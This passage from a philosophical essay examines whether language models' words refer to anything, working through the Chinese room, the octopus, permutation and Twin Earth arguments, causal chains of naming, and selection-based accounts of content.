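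A substitution test on text cannot detect this gap. A text-only model might treat "red" and "the colour of ripe tomatoes" alike in every sentence about colour without being able to apply either to a tomato. For models that also process images, the contexts can include pictures, such as a photograph of a car with the question "Is this car ___?" Chalmers (2023) points out in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* that such models have elements of sensory grounding, and that models that control a robot's body also have elements of bodily grounding. The link from camera to word is the kind of entry link that Sellars described, whether or not the model has any experience of red.

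A camera would help a model much less with the word "pain". It could help the model recognise that someone else is in pain, and the model could infer that the person needs help. But people don't find out that they are in pain by looking. The pain itself leads them to say "That hurts" and to pull their hand away from the stove. A text model can learn to write "That hurts" in the right places, but this shows only that it has learned when people write it. To use "I am in pain" as people do, it would need an internal state that plays the role of pain and prompts the words. Swapping "pain" for "ache" in a prompt can't show whether a model has such a state, since a model without one could treat the two words exactly alike.

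## Why processing alone may not settle what a word is about

Even if two terms had exactly the same conceptual role in a model, that might not settle what either of them refers to. Conceptual role, as far as a model trained only on text has it, is a matter of processing, meaning the model's internal states and computations. Several well-known arguments suggest that processing alone does not determine what a word is about. People often run them together, but their conclusions differ:

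| Argument | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Chinese room and octopus | Handling the forms of words correctly is not enough for meaning |
| Permutation | Fixing which sentences are true does not fix what their words refer to |
| Newman's objection | A purely structural description fits any collection with enough members |
| Twin Earth | Two systems can process everything alike and still refer to different things |

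Only the Chinese room and octopus arguments are meant to show that computers lack something people have. The other arguments apply to people too, if we consider only what happens inside their heads.

### The Chinese room and the octopus

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it. Searle follows the rules and hands back symbols that, unknown to him, are perfect answers. He had in mind programs from the 1970s that answered questions about restaurant visits, such as whether a man who stormed out over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. In the room, Searle does everything such a program does but understands no Chinese.

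He later put the argument into premises, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990):

1. Programs are purely formal: they manipulate symbols without regard to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents.
3. Manipulating forms is neither the same as having contents nor enough for it.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Many critics answered that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. A critic can insist that he would then contain a second system that does understand. Searle saw no reason to believe this except that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

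The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this narrow conclusion about programs from Searle's broader one, that minds must result from biological processes. It adds that Searle later restated the conclusion in terms of consciousness, which the original argument does not directly support. Only the narrow conclusion matters for what a model's words are about.

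*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) adapted the idea to language models. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Its replies to small talk are convincing. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, "Cool idea, great job!" is still a plausible reply, because B often wrote that. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

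Their argument is roughly this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives nothing but expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not contain enough information to learn the relation.
4. Therefore, such a system cannot learn meaning.

Unlike Searle, whose room passes every test, Bender and Koller expected the lack of meaning to show up in behaviour eventually. That prediction now looks wrong, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that chatbots also learn from people's ratings and often from pictures, and they had allowed that such extra data might teach a system some meaning. They similarly argued that a model trained only on computer programs could not learn what the programs do unless the collection included tests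 that pair inputs with correct outputs and the model could recognise them as tests.

The best reply is that the argument assumes training on form can produce only form. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls this a hidden premise. A model trained only to predict which words follow which may still learn something more, and whether it does is an empirical question. Søgaard gives a reason to expect that it does. Most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they have to become good at guessing the rest. For example, knowing that cars are vehicles helps a model guess how a story about buying a car continues.

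This works better against Bender and Koller than against Searle, who would say that whatever training produces is still a program. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that Searle's third premise was also an open empirical question. They compared him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. Searle answered that symbols, considered purely as symbols, lack the physical powers that magnets have. But he also said he had tried to prove only that a program by itself doesn't make a computer think, not that computers cannot think. His conclusion therefore allows that a model's words could have meaning because of something other than the program.

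Søgaard's point about memory supports the view that models learn how expressions relate to each other. He calls this inferential semantics, and it is close to conceptual role. His point does not show that the models' words refer to anything.

### One systematic swap

Searle remarked that he could interpret the symbols in the room as chess moves while someone at the window took them for stock market predictions. He didn't work out either interpretation, and a long conversation about hamburgers probably wouldn't also make sense as a game of chess. The permutation argument, which goes back to W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam, gives a method of reinterpretation that always works.

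Suppose a world contains only a cat named "Tom", a dog named "Rex" and a cherry named "Ruby", and the dog chases the cat. Now suppose we change the interpretation of the language by replacing the cat with the cherry, the dog with the cat, and the cherry with the dog.

| Expression | Normally applies to | After the swap applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | the cat | the cherry |
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
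| "Ruby" | the cherry | the dog |
| "is a cat" | the cat | the cherry |
| "is an animal" | the cat, the dog | the cherry, the cat |
| "chases" | the dog and the cat, in that order | the cat and the cherry, in that order |

"Tom is a cat" was true because "Tom" referred to the cat. It is still true, because "Tom" now refers to the cherry and "is a cat" applies to the cherry. "Rex chases Tom" also stays true because "chases" now applies to the cat and the cherry, even though the cat isn't chasing the cherry. "Ruby is an animal" stays false, since "Ruby" now refers to the dog and "is an animal" no longer applies to the dog. "Every cat is an animal" is also still true.

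This is no accident of the example. Write $I(a)$ for what a name $a$ refers to, $I(F)$ for the set of things to which a predicate $F$ applies, and $\pi$ for the swap. Because $\pi$ never sends two objects to the same place,

$$\pi(I(a)) \in \pi[I(F)] \quad\text{exactly when}\quad I(a) \in I(F)$$

The same holds for predicates like "chases" that apply to pairs. Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values, and so do all the longer sentences we build from them with words like "not", "and" and "every". Adding "necessarily" to the language doesn't help, because we can make a similar swap in every possible situation.

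Some of Quine's swaps are stranger than this one. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a course handout, gives an example that replaces every object with the whole world minus that object. "Harry" then refers to everything except Harry, "is tall" applies to the world minus any one tall thing, and "Harry is tall" keeps its truth value.

The argument against processing alone is then:

1. Suppose that the only thing that fixes what words refer to is which sentences come out true.
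2. For any interpretation that makes the right sentences true, a swap yields another that makes exactly the same sentences true.
3. Therefore, nothing fixes what the words refer to.

For a language model, we can use the probabilities it assigns to sentences in place of their truth. Swapping one interpretation for another changes no word in any text and no number in the model, so the model's processing fits both equally well.

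A natural objection is that cats make people say "cat" and cherries don't. Putnam replied that adding the sentence "'Cat' refers to the things that cause people to say 'cat'" only adds more text, and a swap can reinterpret "cause" and "refers" along with everything else. Reynolds's *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* discusses a similar objection, that Quine's swaps fail to preserve the relations between words and experience.

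David Lewis gave the best reply in *Putnam's Paradox*. The causal proposal requires that cats actually cause the use of the word, not just that a sentence about causes comes out true. Lewis himself preferred a different requirement, that some things are better candidates for reference than others. The class of cats is natural, for instance, while the class of everything except one cat or another is not. This seems right, and it explains how words can refer to definite things. But it appeals to causes or to how the world divides into kinds, and neither is part of a model's processing.

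As PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains, Putnam wanted to refute metaphysical realism by showing that it leads to the absurd result that "cat" might refer to cherries. Another way to avoid this result is to use our own words to state what they refer to, and say no more. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) discusses a version of this for numbers, in which all we can say is that "27" refers to 27. This may satisfy us about our own language, but it doesn't help with a model's vectors, because we can't state what a vector refers to until we have decided how to translate it.

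### The "inherent ambiguity barrier"

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, makes a related argument about language models in particular. It imagines two communities instead of two interpretations of one language:

1. People have a set of concepts and a vocabulary with one word for each. How they use the words determines how probable each word is in each context.
2. Another community, say of intelligent ants, could live in so different a world that it shares no concept with us, and yet have the same number of concepts.
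3. The probabilities in the ants' language could be practically the same as in ours. Since the form of a word is arbitrary, the ants could even use the same words.
4. A language model learns only the words and their probabilities.
5. Therefore, nothing it has learned determines whether a word stands for our concept or the ants' concept.

Nissani concludes that a model's words are completely detached from their meanings.

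The third step is the weakest. Nissani defends it by saying that "what exists, is possible", but the existence of our probabilities shows only that a community with our concepts can have them. For the ants to have the same probabilities, every recipe, love letter and tax form that people have written would need a counterpart among the ants that has the same wording and makes as much sense. Quine and Putnam don't need such a coincidence, because they use a swap to construct the second interpretation from the first.

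The conclusion is also stronger than the premises allow. Even if the ants exist and their texts are just like ours, the model learned from our texts, not theirs. This could be what makes its words refer to our world, even if it cannot tell the difference. People also need something beyond processing to settle what their words refer to. In Nissani's account, a person escapes the ambiguity by having concepts, but those differ from the ants' concepts partly in how they relate to the physical world.

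Nissani adds that current models evidently have no set of concepts, because their architecture doesn't include one. But the architecture is a poor guide to what a model has learned in training. It doesn't include the Eiffel Tower's location either, yet researchers found a representation of that location in a trained model and changed it.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised his objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world and not what it is like in itself. Suppose someone tells you that there are three things and a relation, and that the first thing stands in this relation to the second and the second to the third. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, you have learned only that there are at least three things, because any three things can be given a relation with this structure. For a spoon,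 the Eiffel Tower and your left shoe, the relation could consist of the pairs "spoon, Eiffel Tower" and "Eiffel Tower, left shoe".

Applied to a language model, the argument is:

1. Suppose that a model's processing determines only a structure, a pattern of relations among its states.
2. The states are about any collection of things that has the same structure.
3. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, every collection with enough members has that structure.
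4. Therefore, the states are no more about one such collection than about another.

Putnam, in *Realism and Reason*, used a similar construction to argue that an ideal scientific theory must be true. If the theory is consistent and implies that there are infinitely many things, then by a theorem of logic it has an interpretation with as many things as the world contains. We can pair these with the things in the world and take the theory's words to refer to their counterparts. Newman's objection differs from the permutation argument, which needs a correct interpretation to start from. Newman starts with a bare structure and shows how little we can learn from it.

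The standard reply is that not just any list of pairs counts as a relation. If the relation has to be a real one, such as similarity in colour, then spoons and shoes don't qualify, and saying that a collection has the structure becomes a substantial claim. Søgaard replies along these lines. A fixed formula determines the distances between a model's vectors, so we cannot choose them to suit ourselves. Søgaard also counts something as a model of the world only if people can interpret its relations, for example as distance in time or as one thing being a kind of another.

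Besides fixing the distances inside the model, we need to restrict the relations between things in the world, because Newman's trick works by choosing those relations. Requiring the relations to be interpretable addresses this, but then something besides structure has to determine which relations count. Sutter and colleagues' result calls for the same kind of restriction on mappings, because unlimited mappings can make a network match any algorithm for its task.

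### Matching languages without a dictionary

Søgaard replies more directly to the idea that a model's words could be about anything. Researchers have matched English words with their translations in another language without a dictionary, using word vectors trained separately on text in each language. This would be impossible if the structure of a word space were arbitrary.

Distances between words can be enough to match them across languages. Suppose that in the English space "dog" and "cat" are 3 units apart, "cat" and "car" are 6, and "dog" and "car" are 7. If the German space has the same three distances between "Hund", "Katze" and "Auto", only the correct translation, out of six possible pairings, preserves them all. If all three words were equally far apart, the six pairings would be equally good. Real word spaces are irregular enough to avoid this problem, but they match only approximately.

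Researchers first did this with a little help. They took a few dozen known pairs, such as the numbers from 1 to 50 or words that one language had borrowed from the other, and found the mapping $W$ that brings the English vectors $x_i$ closest to their German partners $y_i$, for example by minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

The same mapping then places the other English words near their translations. Later methods need no pairs. One network moves the English vectors into the German space, and a second network learns to distinguish the moved vectors from the real German ones. The two train against each other until the second can no longer distinguish them. If training succeeds, the German word nearest to each English word is its translation.

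Bender and Koller anticipated this. They wrote that if translation systems trained on separate texts became as accurate as those trained on translated sentences, it would seem to contradict their view. They responded that accurate translation might not require understanding.

Søgaard argues that if models had learned only how the expressions of one language relate to each other, nobody could extract a bilingual dictionary from them, so they must have learned more. This doesn't follow, because extraction works by relying on the resemblance between the relations among English words and the relations among German words. Someone who spoke neither Hungarian nor Finnish could in principle compile a bilingual dictionary by matching the patterns of relations in a Hungarian thesaurus with those in a Finnish one, and still not know what any of the words mean.

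Alignment shows that the structure of a word space depends on what people talk about. Speakers of English and German both have dogs, cats and cars, and say similar things about them. This makes Nissani's ants even less plausible, since a community in a completely different world would presumably have a differently shaped word space.

#### Weak and strong reference

The other space can also represent something other than language, such as pictures. Søgaard used some known pairs of pictures and words to find a mapping from an image model's vectors to BERT's. For 68% of the pictures tested, the right word was then among the nearest 100 of 79,059 candidates, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance.

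Søgaard calls a link between words and some representation of the world, such as an image model's vectors or measurements of brain activity, weak referential semantics. Strong referential semantics would link words to the world itself. He claims only that the evidence supports the weak kind, and adds that people generally have no direct access to the world either, only to representations of it. But a person's representation of a dog is normally about dogs, not just another representation. Weak reference therefore leaves open what the image model's vectors are about.

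Eichholtz (2023), in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, rejects the proposal altogether. One objection is that the methods for aligning the spaces cause "semantic contamination", presumably because whoever supplies the starting pairs already knows which word goes with which picture. Another is that sharing a structure is a kind of resemblance, and resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Putnam (1981) made the same point in *Reason, Truth and History* with the example of a line in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill. Resemblance alone doesn't make the line represent Churchill, and the printed name "Winston Churchill" represents him without looking like him.

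Søgaard's answer is that models use the resemblance. They draw inferences from the distances between their vectors, and models whose structure matches better also tend to perform better. This is a relevant difference from the line in the sand. However, this answer explains reference by how the system uses the resemblance and what counts as success for it, rather than by the resemblance alone.

Successful alignment also fails to answer Putnam, even when the match is unique. Alignment matches the points in one structure to the points in another, whereas Putnam asked what either structure is about. Suppose we have correctly matched "dog" with "Hund". We can now apply the same swap to both languages, so that both words refer to cherries. No vector moves, so "Hund" is still the only good match for "dog". The two words still translate each other because they still refer to the same things.

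Matching the vector for "dog" with the vector that an image model computes from photographs of dogs does not settle what the word is about. If we consider only the two sets of vectors, we can reinterpret both together, taking both of these vectors to be about cherries. That interpretation is absurd because the photographs were taken of dogs, but a comparison of the vectors does not include that fact.

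### Twin Earth for language models

The permutation argument relies on interpretations that nobody takes seriously, but Putnam's other famous argument, Twin Earth, compares two sensible ones. In *Meaning and reference*, Putnam (1973) argued that two common assumptions cannot both be true. One is that whether people know what a term means depends only on their state of mind. The other is that a term's meaning determines what it applies to. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. People there call it "water", drink it and wash in it. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earthling and their double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about "water". Yet according to Putnam, the Earthling's word referred to H₂O and the double's word to XYZ.

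With language models we don't even need to assume that two people could be exactly alike inside, because training can produce exact duplicates:

1. Collect everything that people on Earth had written by 1750, and everything that people on Twin Earth had written. Suppose that the two collections are identical, word for word.
2. Train one model on each, with the same architecture, the same random starting numbers and the same order of texts. The finished models contain exactly the same numbers.
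3. If a model's words refer to anything, they refer to what the writers of its training text were referring to.
4. Therefore, if the models' words refer at all, "water" refers to H₂O in one model and to XYZ in the other.
5. Therefore, processing alone does not determine reference.

No substitution test can detect this difference. If $A$ and $B$ are the two models, then for every term $t$ and every context $c$,

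$$P_A(\cdot \mid c[t]) = P_B(\cdot \mid c[t])$$

Any swap has the same result in both models, and patching doesn't distinguish them either. Moving the vector for "water" from one model to the other would change nothing because the vectors are identical.

The difficulty can also arise within a single model. Suppose people on Twin Earth spell their word "woter", and we train one model on texts from both planets. "Water" and "woter" occur equally often in the same kinds of sentences, so a well-trained model will treat them as interchangeable, except in questions about spelling. The two words pass the substitution test but refer to different liquids. Putnam gave a more everyday example. He could not tell an elm from a beech and knew much the same things about both, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. A small model that has learned only that elms and beeches are large trees may be in a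 similar position.

One could resist the argument by denying that the words on the two planets differ. Perhaps "water" in 1750 meant the clear liquid in rivers, and applied to both H₂O and XYZ. On this view, what a word applies to depends on what its users believe. The *New Statesman* illustrates the problem with a hairless cat. If you call it a cat and I say it isn't one, the view implies that we don't disagree, because we are using "cat" for different things and are both right. Most people would say that one of us is wrong. Putnam's opponents can still accept his point for some words and not for others, and it is less convincing for "chair" than for "water".

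Another source of resistance is that it seems strange for identical computer files to differ in meaning. Søgaard imagines two companies that take copies of the same model and train one to avoid sexism and the other to be socialist. By chance, the resulting models are identical. Surely neither understands language better than the other, but the same output from each could still refer to different things, just as photographs of identical twins can match in every detail although each shows only one of them.

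The third premise is the most open to doubt. Someone who thinks a model's words don't refer to anything won't accept that the models trained on the two planets refer to different liquids. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, agree that inferences are not enough to determine reference, but they don't conclude that models fail to refer. They think the key question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of a name, such as "Peano", traces back to the person it names.

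## What outside the model could fix reference

Externalists have two main proposals about how facts outside a model could give its words reference. A word might inherit its reference from the people who wrote the training text. Or a model's internal states might be about things in the world because training selected them for carrying information about those things. Defenders of each proposal think it can work even for a model trained only on text.

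### Joining a chain of speakers

Most people who use the name "Peano" never met the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. According to Saul Kripke, the name refers to him because somebody once gave it to him and speakers have passed it on to one another ever since.

Mandelkern and Linzen show that a speaker can refer to someone he knows almost nothing about. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. When Luke texts it to a friend, he says something false about Peano. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, he would be saying something true about Gödel. Luke can refer to Peano without any experience of him and with hardly a correct belief about him, because his use of the name goes back to Peano through other people.

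Suppose that a language model learns from the same sentence and repeats it. A sceptic may object that the model received only a string of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the string has a history, which Luke cannot inspect either. They do not claim to have proved that the model refers to Peano, since it might not belong to the community of speakers in the right way. Membership may require drawing some of the usual inferences, which models do well. It may also require an intention to use words as others do, though only an implicit one, because young children refer to things without thinking about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have such intentions.

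They end with a man called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to send messages like "Get me out of here!", most of us would accept that he could also refer to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. But Izzy has a human mind, so he may have something else that reference requires and a model lacks.

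### Does joining the chain take an intention?

Suppose Luke likes the sound of "Peano" and gives the name to his cat. His new use comes from the old one, but it does not refer to the mathematician. To exclude such cases, Kripke required people who learn a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from.

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that models can do without this intention. People need it because they are free to start using a name for something else, such as a cat. Koch assumes that a model has no mental states, so it can't decide to do this. Developers also build models to keep using words as people used them in the training text, so the design provides the continuity that the intention provides in people.

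Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy "needlessly controversial". Models build vectors from statistics, which people do not seem to do, and a model without perception can't look at a beach ball and describe it as red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that a different mechanism can continue the same practice, and that people can refer to things they can't recognise. This seems right, since Luke could refer to Peano without being able to recognise him.

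Green's proposal starts from a person who utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it, but with some sensitivity to its grammar. The word "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Models are sensitive to grammar too, so Green concludes that their words keep their usual meanings. Koch answers that the person must at least intend to produce a sentence of Swahili, because someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not said the word. But if a model's design can replace the intention to preserve a name's reference, Green could say that it also replaces the intention to speak a certain language, and it is hard to see why Koch should allow only the first replacement.

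Other critics reject the replacement altogether. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that models cannot plausibly have these intentions. The question is whether reference requires intentions or whether they are just how people keep their use of a word continuous. The case of Luke's cat supports only the weaker claim that something has to prevent the use from changing. But a tape recorder also preserves the use of a name, and nobody counts it as a speaker. Perhaps a model's words refer only as recorded words do.

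### Copied meaning and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example of a page about Shakespeare that blows into a faulty photocopier. The name on the copies still refers to the poet, although nobody meant to make the copies. Their words have derivative meaning, which comes from their causal connection to words that a person wrote. On the view they examine, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and all their words have derivative meaning.

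Since models mostly write new sentences instead of copying old ones, Lederman and Mahowald first consider two much simpler programs:

- One program copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the combination is a fluke.
- Another program takes a sentence from a person and replaces the name in it with a random one. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

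A language model has to preserve more than grammar, since a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it must also pass on intelligibility, so that someone could understand its sentences using the conventions of English. Models seem to do this, since they learn from intelligible text and mostly write intelligible text. If they had learned from gibberish, they would write gibberish.

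This requirement also helps with Søgaard's complaint that causal chains make meaning too easy to attain. A model that has learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop is also causally connected to its training text. But it would write gibberish, so by Lederman and Mahowald's standard its sentences would mean nothing.

Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and relate some facts. It described a "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was later executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference if nobody had used it for him before. In a more extreme case, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. Nobody could have referred to those parts before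 the model drew them.

If a model has no intentions, the reference of a new name has to come from somebody else's. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

| Whose intentions? | Objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers during training | Models without this training could probably also use new names |
| The developers | One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred |
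| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer |
| Readers | Readers can also find meaning in marks that the wind made in the sand |

The objection about developers also applies to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, which denies that a model's names are links in human chains of communication but holds that they refer because of the intentions behind the model's design.

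The objection about users is less convincing because it relies on a judgement that many people may not share, about a prompt that nobody wrote. Someone who asks for a new name for a historical figure has arguably set up the naming already, and leaves only the choice of figure and name to the model.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever gave the most developed version of the view that readers help fix reference in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. They thought the usual externalist theories were too closely tailored to human beings, and proposed that a system's words mean whatever would give their interpreter the most knowledge. Marks made by the wind are too random to give anyone knowledge, so they have no meaning on this view. Lederman and Mahowald reply with the example of a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like "rain". English speakers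 could learn about the next day's weather from the croak, but the frog is not using an English word.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models may have intentions after all. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well, which means that the assumption gives accurate predictions in many situations and is easy to apply. Falling apples don't qualify, because gravity explains their fall better than a desire to reach the ground. A language model might qualify, even if it isn't conscious, and it could then intend "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald do not commit to interpretationism, which many philosophers reject.

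Substitution is useful for testing new names. Suppose we introduce "Marion Starlight" as a new name for Robespierre. Later in the same conversation, we could ask questions such as "Who were ___'s main rivals?" with each name in the blank. If the answers match, and differ from the answers for Danton, the model is probably using the new name for Robespierre. The test assumes, but can't establish, that "Robespierre" already refers to him.

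It can also help to distinguish a name from a description. A model that had learned only Luke's false sentence might treat "Peano" and "the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete" alike in most contexts, although the name refers to Peano and the description to Gödel. We could separate the two by telling the model that Gödel produced the proof. If it uses the name as we do, it should conclude that it was wrong about Peano. If it concludes instead that Peano and Gödel were the same man, it is treating "Peano" as short for the description. We could not learn from either response which man the name refers to, because that depends on the chain.

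### Selected for carrying information

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a model's internal states instead of its words. They argue that a state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection has given it the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but does not have that function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Similarly, edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex have the function of responding to real edges, so their response is an error when a drawing creates the illusion of an edge. Function thus explains how a state can misrepresent, which was Harding's third criterion.

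One can fairly easily argue that a model's states carry information about the world. People write about things they have dealt with, so their text contains information about those things. The model's connection to them is indirect, but most people know about enriched uranium only through what others have said or written, and they can still think about it.

Selection is the harder condition, because predicting the next token is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look first at fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Their argument works like this:

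1. Judges compare two answers to a question such as "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" and prefer the more truthful one.
2. Training makes answers like the preferred one more probable, and so strengthens the internal states that help to produce them.
3. Those states help because they carry information about the world, in this case about when the Wall fell.
4. Carrying this information is therefore their function, and they misrepresent the world when they lead to a false answer.

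The model does not have to be right every time, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood.

Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a marginal procedure and is not why models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it were the only reason their states are about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having content is separate from being impressive, since very simple animals have states with content.

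The role of the judges is a more serious problem. They reward answers they believe, so if they all believed that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training would favour states that lead to this answer. It is therefore unclear whether the states were selected for tracking the facts or the judges' opinions. Wojciech Kryszak raises a related doubt in a comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post. Engineers also tune the controllers of ordinary machines for successful behaviour, and there too a person decides what counts as success. One can reply that the judges' opinions mostly depend on the facts, so selecting for one usually selects for the other. But where the two differ, the history of training may not determine which of them a state represents.

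#### Prediction and board games

Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough to fix reference. There are far more possible descriptions than situations to describe, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict moves from written records of Othello games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but researchers found that its vectors encoded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When the researchers changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying information about the board. They expect such states only in limited domains, because most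 text does not follow rules as strict as those of a game.

The intervention is good evidence that the model uses these states, but it does not establish that they are about Othello. Two people could play a card game with the same structure as Othello and record exactly the same moves. A model trained on their records could contain the same numbers as Othello-GPT. If its states were about cards, the reason would be where the records came from.

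#### Cameras and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a camera nor a body is necessary to connect a model to the world, since fine-tuning on text can do this, and that neither is sufficient. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps, which a separate controller carries out. The language model never learns from the robot's successes and failures, so its states acquire no new functions. RT-2, by contrast, was trained further on robot actions, and this training favours states that help the robot achieve its goals.

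They also doubt that CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, has states about the things in the pictures, because its only standard of success is a correct match. This seems too strict. Tracking whether a photograph shows a dog helps CLIP find the right caption, much as tracking the board helps Othello-GPT predict the next move. If a narrow task can select for states about the world in Othello-GPT, it is not clear why it can't in CLIP.

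### The objection from identical copies

Søgaard thinks an appeal to history has absurd consequences. Suppose a language model, A, is already so good at conversation that fine-tuning leaves all its weights unchanged, and call the fine-tuned version B. If fine-tuning is what gives a model's words reference, then B's words refer and A's do not, even though the two models are identical. If people download both models and keep copying them, there will soon be many identical files, only some of which contain a model whose words refer.

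Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this kind of result. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. They hold that only the trained model's states have content, because nothing in the untrained model's history makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even a little training could begin to change that.

Externalism predicts such differences, as it does for the models trained on Earth and Twin Earth, so pointing them out does not refute it. Søgaard's example also has two weaknesses. First, selection can preserve states as well as change them, so fine-tuning might give B's states a function by leaving them unchanged when it would have corrected worse ones. Second, if prediction training can give some states content, some of A's states may have it too.

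Externalism has another problem that is harder to avoid. Identical models do the same things in the same circumstances, so a difference in the content of their states doesn't affect what they do. A defender can say that content explains other things, such as why the states are there and why using them tends to lead to true answers.

### Six positions

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions and adds a sixth. The positions differ on whether models grasp the relations among words, and on whether reference comes from a structure inside the model that matches the world or from outside causes. Søgaard counts Baggio and Murphy among those who hold that models grasp only relations among words. *On the referential capacity of language models* is their reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Patrick Butlin defends the position that only chatbots refer, because they learn from the people they talk to.

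| Position | Relations among words | Reference from inside | Reference from outside | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | No | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Relations only | Yes | No | No | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| Matching structure | Yes | Yes | No | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| Chains of communication | Yes | No | Yes | Mandelkern and Linzen; Cappelen and Dever; Koch; Lederman and Mahowald |
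| Chatbots only | Yes | No | Only in chatbots | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Combined | Yes | Yes | Yes | Søgaard |

The table simplifies some views. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not quite fit where Søgaard puts them, since they allow that prediction training may be enough in some domains.

Søgaard prefers the combined position because different words seem to need different explanations. A chain of communication suits proper names, while the structure of a model's vectors suits colour words. The claim about names is plausible, since Luke knew too little about Peano to form a structure. But structure can't be the whole explanation even for "red", because the permutation argument applies to any structure. Perhaps outside causes determine what "red" refers to, and the structure determines how well a model can use the word.

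### When behaviour includes action

Many current systems search the web, run programs or control robots as well as write text, and a substitution test could include these actions.

A small model might treat "elm" and "beech" alike. If we let it search a guide to trees, it will find different pages for the two words and describe different leaves, so the words will no longer be interchangeable. The test should compare what the system does with the pages, because the searches themselves would differ even for "sofa" and "couch". Mandelkern and Linzen discuss Putnam's view that an ordinary speaker's "elm" refers to whatever experts call elms. A search makes this reliance on experts visible. But Putnam's "elm" referred to elms before he had looked anything up, so the search may only reveal a connection that already existed.

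Testers also have to say which system they are testing. In the example, "elm" and "beech" are interchangeable for the model alone but not for the model with the guide. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly ask whether the content in a system that plans, searches and runs programs belongs to the language model, a planning component or the whole system as it works over time. They suggest that different components may acquire content in different ways.

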